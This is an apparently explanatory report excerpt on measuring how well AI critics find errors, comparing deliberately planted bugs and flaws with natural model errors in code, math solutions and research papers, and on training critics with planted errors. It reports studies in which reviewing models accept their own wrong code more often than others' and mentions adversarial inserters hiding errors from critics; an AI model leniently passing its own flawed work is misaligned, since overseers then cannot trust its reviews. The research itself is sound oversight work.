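*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) contains a much closer comparison. Choi, Kaya and colleagues built a benchmark called BugSourceBench, which keeps the tasks and tests the same and changes only where the bug comes from. Its main test set has 127 Python tasks, each with four buggy programs:

- Annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution. The researchers encouraged realistic mistakes, such as a wrong constant or a missing edge case.
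- GPT-5 mini tried to solve the task and failed. Annotators then edited its program but kept it wrong.
- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, tried to solve the task and failed.
- gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model, tried to solve the task and failed.

Every program runs but fails at least one test. The errors from Qwen and gpt-oss-20b are natural, since nobody asked either model to write a bug. The researchers also had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B repair all the programs using the output of the failed tests, both before and after they trained it to plant and fix bugs.

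| Source of the bug | Tests failed, on average | Programs failing every test | Repaired before training | Repaired after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People editing correct code | 66.2% | 31.5% | 58.3% | 63.7% |
| People editing a failed draft | 54.2% | 17.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.5% | 29.1% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.5% | 20.5% | 7.0% | 12.6% |

The paper's text gives 30.8% as the untrained model's result on human-planted bugs, but its tables show that this figure is for the edited drafts. In another comparison, the trained repairer scores only 31.7% on human-planted bugs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference from 63.7%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but human-planted bugs were the easiest to repair in both comparisons.

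The share of failed tests does not reveal this gap. The trained model repaired human-planted bugs about seven times as often as Qwen's natural errors, even though both broke about the same share of tests.

The types of error, as labeled by GPT-4o, also differed by source. The edited drafts leaned towards logic errors, gpt-oss-20b's programs towards missed edge cases and violated constraints, and Qwen's towards mistakes with data types and library functions. The researchers also computed an *embedding* of each bug, a list of numbers that places similar code changes close together. A bug's nearest neighbours on other tasks tended to come from the same source.

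Some of this clustering probably comes from how the researchers obtained the programs. An annotator's program differs from the correct solution in a few lines, while a model's failed attempt may differ almost everywhere, including in the parts that work. But the two models' errors also formed separate clusters, so a tampering model that imitated one model's mistakes perfectly might imitate another model's poorly.

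How the programs were written may also explain much of the difference in repair rates. A model can repair a human-planted bug by correcting a few edits in an otherwise correct program, but it may have to rethink the whole solution to repair a failed attempt. The tasks were also hard for models, because the researchers kept only those on which each model had produced a wrong program within 16 attempts. Even GPT-5.2, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet solved fewer than half of them from scratch.

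Repairing a program also differs from criticising it, because a repairer has to fix every error, while a critic gets credit for describing one. Repair without the test output is closer to what a critic does, and the gap between human-planted bugs and Qwen's errors was wider in that condition. GPT-5.2 repaired 67.7% of the human-planted bugs with or without the output, but its repair rate for Qwen's errors fell from 44.9% with the output to 19.7% without it. This suggests that natural model errors are much harder to identify from the code alone, although the test output may also have revealed requirements that were unclear in the task description.

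The trained repairer has the same base model as one of the sources, Qwen, but this probably explains little of the result. The repairer may have failed on Qwen's errors because it tends to make them itself, though it did nearly as badly on gpt-oss-20b's. It repaired 8.7% of Qwen's errors and 12.6% of gpt-oss-20b's, a difference of only five programs. When the researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B instead, it repaired 50.8%, 22.0%, 5.3% and 8.2% of the four groups, which ranks them in the same order.

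BugSourceBench supports the first half of the OpenAI conjecture, that people's planted bugs differ from a model's natural errors. Its sources don't include a model that plants bugs, so it can't show whether a model's planted bugs would be closer to natural errors. The paper's training experiments give some reason to doubt that they would, because when a model was rewarded only for planting valid bugs of suitable difficulty, its bugs seem to have drifted away from realistic ones.

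### Why people's errors come out harder in some studies

McAleese and colleagues found that bugs planted by contractors were harder for people to catch than natural ones, while Choi and colleagues found that human-planted bugs were by far the easiest to repair. Both findings can be right because the studies differ in at least three ways.

OpenAI asked its inserters for subtle bugs, while Choi and colleagues asked theirs for a few small, realistic mistakes. Someone trying to fool a reviewer will presumably insert different errors from someone imitating a careless programmer.

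The studies also filtered the bugs differently. OpenAI's contractors had to check their bugs against a critic, and the Siemens researchers removed faults that too many tests caught. BugSourceBench's annotators only had to make a test fail, so their easy bugs stayed in.

Finally, the studies got their natural errors in different ways. OpenAI used bugs that a person had already noticed, which left out many of the hard ones. Choi and colleagues found theirs by running tests, as Mahmud did, and in those two studies the natural errors were harder for models than the planted ones.

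A less well-known experiment in the OpenAI paper suggests how much this choice matters. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult competition problems and used tests to pair a correct solution with a wrong one. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not help them significantly, and McAleese and colleagues report that critics couldn't spot the bugs. These errors also occurred naturally. If the researchers had compared them with the bugs that contractors planted, they might well have concluded that planted bugs were easier to find.

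### Cost, severity and type

Planting errors with software costs far less than paying contractors, and natural model errors can also be cheap to collect. *Tricky²* uses bugs planted by GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, on the grounds that collecting natural ones at scale is infeasible. But for small tasks with tests, Choi and colleagues collected natural errors by asking models to solve the tasks and keeping the failures. The main expense is diagnosing each failed attempt, which somebody has to do before writing the reference description.

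An evaluator can ask a person or a model for errors of a particular severity, but can't control severity with a mutation rule. Song used 30 critical, 60 major and 60 minor errors, and judging by the logs, Claude Opus 4.6 planted them all.

Rules also produce a narrow mix of errors, which could make model critics look better than they are. Paina and colleagues found that agents searching real projects report more local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, than maintainers fix. Maintainers' fixes more often concern incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the parts of a program that other programs call. A test set of swapped operators would mostly contain the kind of fault these agents already tend to report.

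The natural mix of bugs also changes over time. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) suggests that as models become stronger, low-level bugs decrease and logical and semantic bugs become more prominent. So a tampering model trained on an old model's mistakes will gradually go out of date, and so will a list of error types for human inserters.

### Omissions that a small edit can't imitate

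Both people and models usually plant an error by editing correct code. They can delete a check, but some natural omissions involve a situation the programmer never considered.

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of pull requests in which the second fixed a defect introduced by the first. In one pair, a programmer changed how the testing tool Pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder that keeps a project's installed packages separate. The new code looked for a standard marker file that conda, a popular package manager, did not create, so Pytest began collecting test files from installed packages. The change passed review, and the problem surfaced 23 days later. A critic without information about conda could check every line of the new code and still miss the defect.

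Patel and colleagues gave the original tasks to eleven models. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed the task and avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time. Once the models knew about the defect, they resolved 91.2% of cases. The models were writing code, not reviewing it, but a critic needs the same foresight. An evaluator who wants defects like these can use the code from before the later fix instead of asking an inserter to invent them.

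Planted omissions seem to be harder to find than other planted errors. In Song's study, each piece of work contained one error of each of five types. GPT-5.4, which also saw the original request, found 58% of the factual errors and 53% of the inconsistencies, but only 21% of the missing functionality. Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing in a new session without the request, found 48%, 37% and 19%. The automatic matching gave points for citing the right line, which may have put omissions at a disadvantage and caused part of the difference.

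### Blind spots shared by inserter and critic

A model that plants errors may choose ones that it would overlook itself. If the same model then serves as the critic, its score will be too low. The opposite could also happen, if the critic recognises its own habits. To measure either effect, an evaluator needs at least two inserters and two critics. In this invented example, models A and B each play both roles:

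| | Found by A | Found by B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted by A | 60% | 70% |
| Errors planted by B | 75% | 65% |

On average, the models find 62.5% of the errors they inserted themselves and 72.5% of each other's, so blind spots shared by inserter and critic lower their scores by ten points. Each model finds 67.5% over both sets, but an evaluator who had only A's errors would see B ahead by ten points and might conclude that B was the better critic.

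Song's study, the closest real example with planted errors, used only one inserter. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 found 27.1% of the errors, which it had apparently planted itself, and GPT-5.4 found 39.8% of them. Claude may have a blind spot for its own errors, or GPT-5.4 may simply be a better critic. The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage, because it matched keywords against Korean reference descriptions and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English in the first of three runs. GPT-5.4 wasn't consistently ahead either, since Claude had the higher F1 score on code (40.7% to 29.8%) and GPT-5.4 had the higher score on tutorials (40.7% to 24.5%).

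Researchers have done more complete comparisons with natural errors. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review code written by all ten, without telling them which model wrote it. Each model contributed 109 wrong implementations, each paired with a correct one that the same model wrote for the same request. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of the other models'.

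Most of this effect is general leniency towards their own work, with little change in how well the reviewers tell correct code from wrong code. The same reviewers also rejected only 14% to 34% of their own correct code, compared with 45% to 61% of the other models' correct code. The other seven models showed a smaller difference or none. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of the others'. Recall alone cannot distinguish leniency from a blind spot for one's own errors, so a test that crosses inserters with critics also needs clean twins.

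*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found little sign of a shared blind spot. The reviewing models could edit the code. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failing drafts, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own, and each model fixed three of Claude's. The models differed more in how many of Claude's working drafts they broke. GPT-5.5 broke 13, and Claude broke three.

A critic may also be worse at correcting an error when it appears in the critic's own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors come from outside, with an average blind spot of 64.5%. Evaluators can probably avoid much of this by giving the critic the work in a new session, as somebody else's. It is still unclear whether planting a bug deliberately adds a further blind spot, because the model then knows that it is a bug.

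### Matching the inserter to the purpose

Mutation rules suit frequent checks during development. They cost almost nothing and plant the same errors each time, so a sudden drop in recall probably means something has gone wrong with the critic. But they are a poor basis for predicting how the critic will do on real work.

To predict how well a critic will review model-written code, an evaluator should preferably use natural errors instead of inserted ones. She can have the relevant models attempt tasks that have good tests, keep the failures and pay somebody to describe the errors. For code written by people, she can restore bugs that programmers have since fixed, some of which will be omissions. A tampering model makes more sense where there are no good tests or records of past bugs. Even then, she should collect a few dozen natural errors by hand and check that the critic finds them about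 as often as the planted ones.

Human inserters are worth the expense when the errors require specialist knowledge or have to be serious and indisputable. A cheaper compromise is to have a model draft the errors and an expert revise them. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions, used this method for some of its datasets, and the experts rewrote some of the flaws entirely.

An evaluator comparing critics from different companies should use human inserters or models from at least two of those companies, and report recall separately for each inserter. Inserters who work against a critic, whether people or trained models, are best kept for stress tests, though they also suit critics that will review work by someone who may be hiding errors on purpose.

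## Planting errors in mathematical solutions and scientific papers

An evaluator who plants a bug in a program can usually confirm it with a test that passes before the edit and fails after it. A solution to a math problem has only a final answer to check, and many scientific papers don't have even that. Someone has to argue that the edit is an error and that it matters. Experts can disagree about both, so the answer key is uncertain.

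### Altering one step of a solution

Suppose a rectangle has a perimeter of 26 and an area of 40, and a student has to find its diagonal. If the sides are *a* and *b*, a correct solution is:

1. *a* + *b* = 13 and *ab* = 40.
2. *a*² + *b*² = (*a* + *b*)² − 2*ab*.
3. *a*² + *b*² = 169 − 80 = 89.
4. The diagonal is √89, or about 9.43.

An inserter replaces 2*ab* with *ab* in step 2. If she changes nothing else, step 3 still subtracts 80, although the new step 2 implies subtracting 40. A critic can notice the mismatch without knowing which step is right. It could also reasonably object to step 3, because step 3 no longer follows from step 2.

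She can avoid this by carrying the change through the later steps, so that step 3 becomes 169 − 40 = 129 and the diagonal becomes √129, or about 11.36. Steps 3 and 4 now follow correctly from a false formula, so whether they are errors depends on how the evaluator defines an error. If she counts steps 2, 3 and 4 as wrong, a critic that reports only step 2 has a recall of one out of three, even though it has explained everything that went wrong. If she counts only step 2, a critic that also reports the wrong values in steps 3 and 4 seems to raise two false alarms. Asking for only the first wrong step avoids both problems, but it ignores any separate error later in the solution.

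The final answer is a weaker check than a good set of tests. When the inserter changes only step 2, the answer is still right. For one part of *FindTheFlaws*, researchers had GPT-4 alter expert solutions to problems in mathematics, science and finance. Of the 95 altered solutions left after they reviewed and corrected the results, four still reached the right answer despite significant calculation errors. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the error is serious, either. Writing 9.44 instead of 9.43 makes the answer wrong, but most teachers wouldn't reject the solution for it.

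### Altered steps and natural ones

Researchers often use faulty solutions to test *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of only the answer. PRMBench contains planted errors, while ProcessBench contains natural ones. According to *LSR-Ben* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark, language models wrote PRMBench's wrong steps to fit a list of error types, and people checked that each step matched its type. For ProcessBench, models tried to solve the problems and experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one.

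PRMBench and ProcessBench also differ in size and task. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) gives PRMBench's size, and *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) gives ProcessBench's. The scoring rules below come from *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026).

| | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Planted by models | Made by models trying to solve the problem |
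| Size | Over 6,000 problems, 80,000 labeled steps | 3,400 solutions |
| Task | Judge every step | Find the first wrong step, or accept the solution |
| Score | Ordinary average of two F1 scores, for faulty and correct reasoning | Harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones |

The choice of average matters because a critic that accepts every solution scores 100% on correct solutions and 0% on faulty ones, which gives an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of zero. Scoring every step can also overrate a lenient critic. PRMBench has about 13 labeled steps per problem, and a critic that accepted all 13 steps of a solution with two wrong ones would still judge about 85% of them correctly. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (2026) says that PRMBench also collects a redundancy score for each step, so it counts true but unnecessary steps as flawed.

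Published scores on the two benchmarks therefore can't show whether planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Recent work on ProcessBench does show how much good training labels help critics find natural errors. In the 2025 study of uncertainty-based methods, a model trained on 40,000 carefully chosen examples beat models trained on 200,000 to 500,000 automatically labeled ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a method that beat ordinary training on step labels by 9.2%, but a model trained on far more labeled steps was still the best overall.

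To compare critics' performance on planted and natural errors fairly, an evaluator could alter one step in each of ProcessBench's correct solutions and carry the change through the later steps. She would then ask the same critics to find the first wrong step in these solutions and in the naturally faulty ones. Both sets would draw on the same collection of problems and use the same scoring rule.

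### Experts in place of tests

*FindTheFlaws* contains both planted and natural errors, though in different subjects. Its five datasets came about as follows:

| Dataset | Subject | Source of the errors | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, finance | GPT-4 altered expert solutions | The researchers reviewed each one |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry, physics | GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions and experts revised most of them | Experts, mostly with doctorates |
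| Python650 | Programming | GPT-4 planted bugs in correct programs | Tests, then two programmers |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | GPT-4 answered exam questions and got most of them wrong | Two clinicians |
| CELS | Law, surgery, Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for each of two opposite answers | Two or three experts for every sentence |

The first three datasets contain planted errors, and the medical answers contain natural ones. CELS falls in between. A model told to defend the wrong answer was not trying to get the question right, but nobody told it which mistakes to make. (Lojban is an invented language with a formal grammar.)

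Planting a convincing error in a science solution took expertise. The errors were meant to be subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet and use a calculator. Experts changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts. The researchers also changed the answer choices for 19 questions, most often because the experts couldn't construct an adequate argument for any of the original wrong answers.

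Labeling natural errors was also hard. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question and could look things up, yet for 97 of the 319 questions neither reached the official answer. The researchers set these questions aside, since either the clinicians or the answer key could have been wrong. In the surgery part of CELS, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479. In Lojban, which has stricter rules, the figures were 1,102 and 308. The researchers left the disputed sentences out of their tests, which makes the answer key more reliable but probably also makes the errors more clear-cut than those a critic would meet in practice.

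Even on the remaining questions, a critic could hardly score 100%. When the researchers tested a single clinician in the same way as the models, her description of the error matched the reference in only 34% of the faulty medical answers. They also gave a model the correct and flawed versions of each science solution side by side, and it agreed with the author about the first error in 74% of cases. On Modified TheoremQA it agreed in 93%. An evaluator who measures this agreement first can tell how much of a critic's shortfall comes from the answer key.

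The models in the study date from late 2024 and early 2025, and the best of them already matched or beat individual experts on several datasets, though clearly not on Lojban. GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at telling flawed science solutions from correct ones, but much worse at identifying the error. Similarly, some of Mahmud's reviewers rejected faulty circuits without finding the fault.

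### Breaking a paper's main claim

Human reviewers have faced similar tests. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *FLAWS* that controlled studies have shown experts can miss major errors in a paper and still recommend accepting it.

To test language models, Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers had already checked these papers, so serious natural errors should be fairly rare, and the papers were recent enough that most of the models were unlikely to have trained on them. The researchers then planted errors in four steps:

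1. A model lists the paper's central claims.
2. For each claim, it plants one error that undermines the claim. It may edit several passages to keep the paper consistent.
3. A new session of the same model rejects errors that the edited text gives away, and those that only restate a limitation the paper already admits.
4. The model rejects errors that it considers too easy. It then looks for each remaining error in the altered paper, and the researchers discard those it finds.

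They ran the process once with GPT-5 and once with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The third step removed about 1% of the errors. The fourth left 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's. Some altered papers then failed to compile, and the researchers kept one error from each of the rest. The final set has 265 papers altered by GPT-5 and 448 by Gemini.

Graduate-level researchers checked 58 of the errors, two people to each error, and accepted 57, though with a sample this small the true rate could be as low as about 91%. Even valid errors may not blend into the text. Raters in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) examined 50 contradictions that a model had planted in papers and found that 34% didn't fit with the neighboring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Such traces should make errors easier to find, so the reviewing systems' low scores in that study, if anything, overstate their ability.

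In FLAWS, the critic reads the whole paper and returns up to ten passages that may contain errors, most serious first. The critic counts as finding the planted error at a given *k* if one of its first *k* passages matches any passage that the error affects. A length limit prevents it from quoting large parts of the paper.

| Critic | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | Typical number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
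| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Much of GPT-5 and DeepSeek's lead at *k* = 10 comes from offering more passages. At *k* = 3, all five models are within seven points of one another. The automatic matching agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases, so it probably adds little error. But the critic only has to quote the right passage, so some of the 39.1% may not reflect real understanding of the errors.

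The difficulty filter has a much larger effect and lowers the score. Before the test, GPT-5 had already found, or rejected as too easy, 93% of the errors it planted. On the test it found 30.9% of its own remaining errors, though it had missed all of them during filtering. Luck and the filter's stricter scoring both explain some of this.

GPT-5 found 44.0% of Gemini's errors but a smaller share of its own, more likely because its own were harder than because it has a blind spot for them. The other models also did worse on GPT-5's errors. Gemini, for example, found 23.4% of the errors it had planted itself and 13.6% of GPT-5's. Xi and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-5 wrote better errors or filtered out more of the easy ones.

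### Newer models on whole papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested later models on full papers and did not filter the errors for difficulty. Models planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all more recent than the training data of the models involved. Each altered copy contained four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. The errors had three grades of severity. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add to more than 100.

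The share of errors that five of the reviewing systems found in the astrophysics papers varied greatly by type:

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |

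Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines several models with tools for checking calculations. Claude Code is Claude Opus 4.7 working as an agent. It can run programs, which probably explains why it caught so many numerical errors.

Citation errors were the hardest to find because they can be consistent with everything else in the paper. If an inserter reverses the conclusion of a cited study, only a reader who knows the study will notice. Skepthical, which has to download and read the cited papers, did much better than the other systems on these errors, but not in the machine-learning papers. There it found 53% of them, while three systems that did not have to look anything up found 58% to 60%. The researchers suspect that the models are more familiar with the machine-learning literature. A score on planted citation errors may therefore partly measure what the critic learned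 in training.

The instructions also made a large difference for some models. The figures above come from detailed instructions on what to check. When the request was a single sentence asking for a referee report, Gemini found 12% of the errors instead of 37%, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% instead of 53%, and GPT-5.5 hardly changed. A critic that doesn't mention an error in a general review may still be able to find it, so an evaluator who wants to measure ability should ask for errors explicitly.

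On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors, about twice GPT-5's score on FLAWS. Part of the difference is presumably real progress, but *Auditing AI peer reviewers* includes errors as minor as a typo and scores complete reviews instead of ten ranked passages.

### Flaws in the design of an experiment

Some planted errors are flaws in a research plan. Suppose a proposal compares a new training method with an old one and tunes both equally. An inserter changes the plan to tune only the new method, explaining that the old one already has published settings. This sounds sensible, and many researchers do it, but the new method could now perform better just because it had more tuning.

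In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used language models to plant flaws of this kind in experiment proposals reconstructed from well-regarded machine-learning papers. A model planned each flaw and then edited the proposal to include it. A typical proposal had about 1,050 words, and the edit changed 2% of the text. Automatic checks rejected edits that matched another experiment in the paper, left the experiment effectively unchanged, or could not be recognised as flaws without the original paper. The researchers then removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which left 1,858 pairs of original and tampered proposals.

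The models saw both versions and chose the sounder one. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a model got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. In a second test on 1,000 of the pairs, models rated each version separately from 0 to 100, which is closer to ordinary reviewing. Opus 5 rated the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

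People with graduate training in the field then reviewed 210 pairs. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from these verdicts that 86% of the benchmark is valid. When reviewers rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the edit had changed the experiment, but they considered the change a legitimate alternative or a reasonable trade-off rather than clearly worse. The 86% estimate may be too high, because only one person reviewed each pair and gave the final verdict after seeing the intended flaw.

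Doubtful pairs were more common among those that the models failed. Validators accepted 93% of the reviewed pairs that at least two of three strong models had solved, but only 66% of those that all three had missed. All three models missed 290 of the 1,858 pairs, or 15.6%. If the validators' acceptance rates hold for the whole set, all three missed about 11.9% of the valid pairs. An evaluator who can afford only a few expert reviews should start with the errors that every critic misses.

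Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Search, but Scan*, put much more effort into checking. A model had produced 3,500 candidate questions about errors, some planted in accepted papers and others taken from public reviews of rejected ones. Ten experts discarded 1,700 and revised 1,541 of the remaining 1,800. Many revisions changed the explanation or category of the error, so the edit that planted it may often have been fine. Still, an evaluator who used the model's output unchecked would have scored critics against many faulty reference descriptions.

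Models that chose the tampered proposal had often noticed the flaw but excused it because the tampered version gave more detail, offered a plausible reason or followed common practice. On a harder subset, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the researchers told them that one design had a flaw. A critic can therefore let a planted error in a paper pass because it misjudges how much the error matters, which rarely happens with a program that crashes.

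### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the gap between GPT-5's 39.1% on FLAWS and Opus 5's 77.9% on Tampered ML comes from differences between the tests. A critic reading a FLAWS paper has to search the whole text. In Tampered ML, the critic compares two versions that differ in a few words, so it can see where to look and only has to decide which version is better. It can also guess between them. Opus 5 is also much newer than GPT-5. Both benchmarks removed easy errors, but they used different models and rules, which could have widened or narrowed the gap.

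The length of a paper probably explains less than one might expect about why models miss its errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 natural errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. No model found more than about 21% of them. For 36 of the errors, the researchers also showed the models only the page that contained the error. This raised o3's recall by 8.5 percentage points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 2.1, while one of the weaker models did not improve. The researchers had left out errors in proofs and errors spread over several sections, so a single page should usually have been enough to find the error.

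GPT-5.5's 81% on full machine-learning papers also suggests that a critic can find planted errors even in a long text. To measure the effect of each format directly, an evaluator could give the same critic the same errors in three formats: the full paper, a single page, and a single page next to the original. The difference between the two single-page scores would show how much the critic gains from seeing the correct version, and the drop from the page alone to the full paper would show how much it loses by having to search.

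## Training critics on planted errors

Planted errors can also be used to train a critic. Whoever plants an error knows what a good critique should mention, and can reward a model for mentioning it. But the model may learn to find one inserter's errors without getting much better at finding anyone else's.

### How a planted bug becomes a reward

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI also used for ChatGPT. Most of the answers in the training data had gone through tampering. The training had four steps:

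1. A model writes several critiques of each answer.
2. Contractors who know about the planted bug rate the critiques and rank them by overall quality.
3. A reward model learns to predict the rankings.
4. The critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring kinds of critique more likely.

The critic's reward is a prediction of how people would rank the whole critique, with no separate points for mentioning the planted bug. The bug therefore influences training only through the contractors' rankings. The contractor who changed the end time in `merge_bookings` will probably favor a critique that reports the change, even if the critique is clumsy.

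CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, and CriticGPT then received less training. Even without the search procedure, it missed inserted bugs much less often than ChatGPT. By a simple extrapolation, the researchers estimated that to do as well, a model trained like ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The test bugs came from the same contractors as the training bugs, so the estimate may not hold for other kinds of bug.

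### Training without tampered code

To test whether tampering mattered, the researchers also trained critics only on comparisons between critiques of unaltered answers. These critics did far worse on both inserted bugs and natural bugs that annotators had found. The scores for these critics came only from GPT-4, with no human ratings reported.

The researchers suspect that disagreement between raters was the cause, since contractors agree less often about critiques when they have no description of a bug. Inconsistent rankings give a reward model much less to learn from. If each rater picks the better critique 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 40 raters to be as reliable as one rater who is right 90% of the time.

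The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Unaltered answers without a severe bug also give a critic few chances to learn what a good catch looks like. And because tampering supplied most of the training data, a critic trained without it may have done worse only because it had fewer examples. Still, that critic's weaker performance on detected bugs suggests that the planted bugs taught CriticGPT something that carried over to natural ones.

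The researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with a training set-up closer to CriticGPT's. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on detected bugs than this version.

### Errors the critic learned to leave out

McAleese and colleagues don't explain why CriticGPT learned to omit types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, but a reward for accurate critiques could easily cause this. Suppose the rankings in effect give a critique one point for each correct comment and subtract a quarter of a point for each false one. If the critic's comments about boundary errors are correct 40% of the time in the training data, each gains 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.25 points on average. If its comments about timing faults are correct only 10% of the time, because contractors seldom plant such faults, each loses 0.125 points on average, and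 the critic learns to leave those comments out.

In real projects the same suspicion might be right 30% of the time, which would make the comment worth 0.125 points. The critic may be able to recognise timing faults well and still not report them.

### Results on natural errors

Despite these omissions, CriticGPT did well on natural bugs. Raters preferred its critiques of the detected bugs to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time and to the contractors' 63% of the time. The published 69% confidence intervals extend two to three points either way, and 95% intervals would also exclude an even split. CriticGPT used its search procedure here, so its lead over ChatGPT doesn't come from reinforcement learning alone. But the search depends on the reward model, which was trained largely on critiques of tampered code.

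CriticGPT also found problems outside code. Most of the "flawless" answers from ChatGPT's training data did not involve code, yet when CriticGPT flagged a problem in one, people confirmed a serious problem 24% of the time. Prioritizing answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly made catching a problem more likely and reduced the number of invented ones. The researchers don't report the same test with ChatGPT as the critic, so it is unclear how much of this ability came from the planted bugs and how much GPT-4 already had.

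### Older bug detectors

Researchers trained models on planted bugs for years before CriticGPT, and many of those models failed on real code. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) trained two models together in a system called BugLab. A selector introduced bugs into correct Python code through small edits, such as swapping two arguments or using the wrong variable, and a detector had to locate and undo them. The researchers trained the selector to choose the edits that the detector handled worst.

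Their best detector located and repaired 70.3% of randomly planted bugs but only 26.4% of 2,374 real bugs of the same general types. The selector had learned to make bugs that were hard to find, but not in realistic proportions. Swapped arguments made up 24% of its bugs but 12% of the real ones, while wrong comparisons made up 7% of its bugs and 17% of the real ones.

Some of the selector's edits weren't bugs. Python's `find` returns −1 when it can't find the text and never returns anything lower, so `x.find(y) <= -1` and `x.find(y) == -1` mean the same thing. The detector often proposed replacing the first with the second, which Allamanis and colleagues attributed to the selector treating such edits as bugs. When they ran the detector on popular Python packages, only 19 of its 1,000 warnings identified real bugs.

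In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) separated two causes of this kind of failure. They trained a detector on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a randomly planted wrong variable. The detector was nearly perfect on new bugs planted the same way. When they replaced the planted bugs in the test with real ones, recall fell by 56% and precision by 7%. When they also added a realistic amount of correct code, precision fell to 3%.

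They then trained the detector in two phases, first on about 147,000 planted bugs and as many correct functions, then on only 626 real bugs among roughly 119,000 correct functions. The table compares this detector with versions trained in other ways, all tested on 336 real bugs and 61,539 other functions. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Training data | Real bugs flagged | False alarms |
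|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 119 | about 3,350 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 |
| Planted and real bugs together | 81 | about 1,350 |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs among mostly correct code | 21 | 38 |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs among mostly correct code | 46 | 25 |

The last two rows differ only in where the bugs in the second phase came from. Using real bugs more than doubled the number the detector flagged and reduced false alarms. But real bugs helped little when used alone, because the detector learned to call everything correct, or when planted bugs far outnumbered them. The full method still missed most of the bugs. These detectors were tiny by today's standards and handled only a few types of mistake, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Training on many planted errors and then a few hundred natural ones could still suit a modern critic.

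### Training an inserter and a repairer together

Newer systems can plant almost any bug instead of choosing from a fixed list of edits. In *self-play*, an inserter model plants bugs and a repairer, often the same model, learns to fix them. As the repairer improves, the inserter has to find harder bugs. Wei and colleagues used self-play on whole projects, while *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* used it on single functions. The latter's benchmark compares bugs from four sources.

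Choi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B play both roles. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The inserter reads a task and a correct solution, and writes four altered versions.
2. The software runs the tests. A version counts as a valid bug if it runs and fails at least one test.
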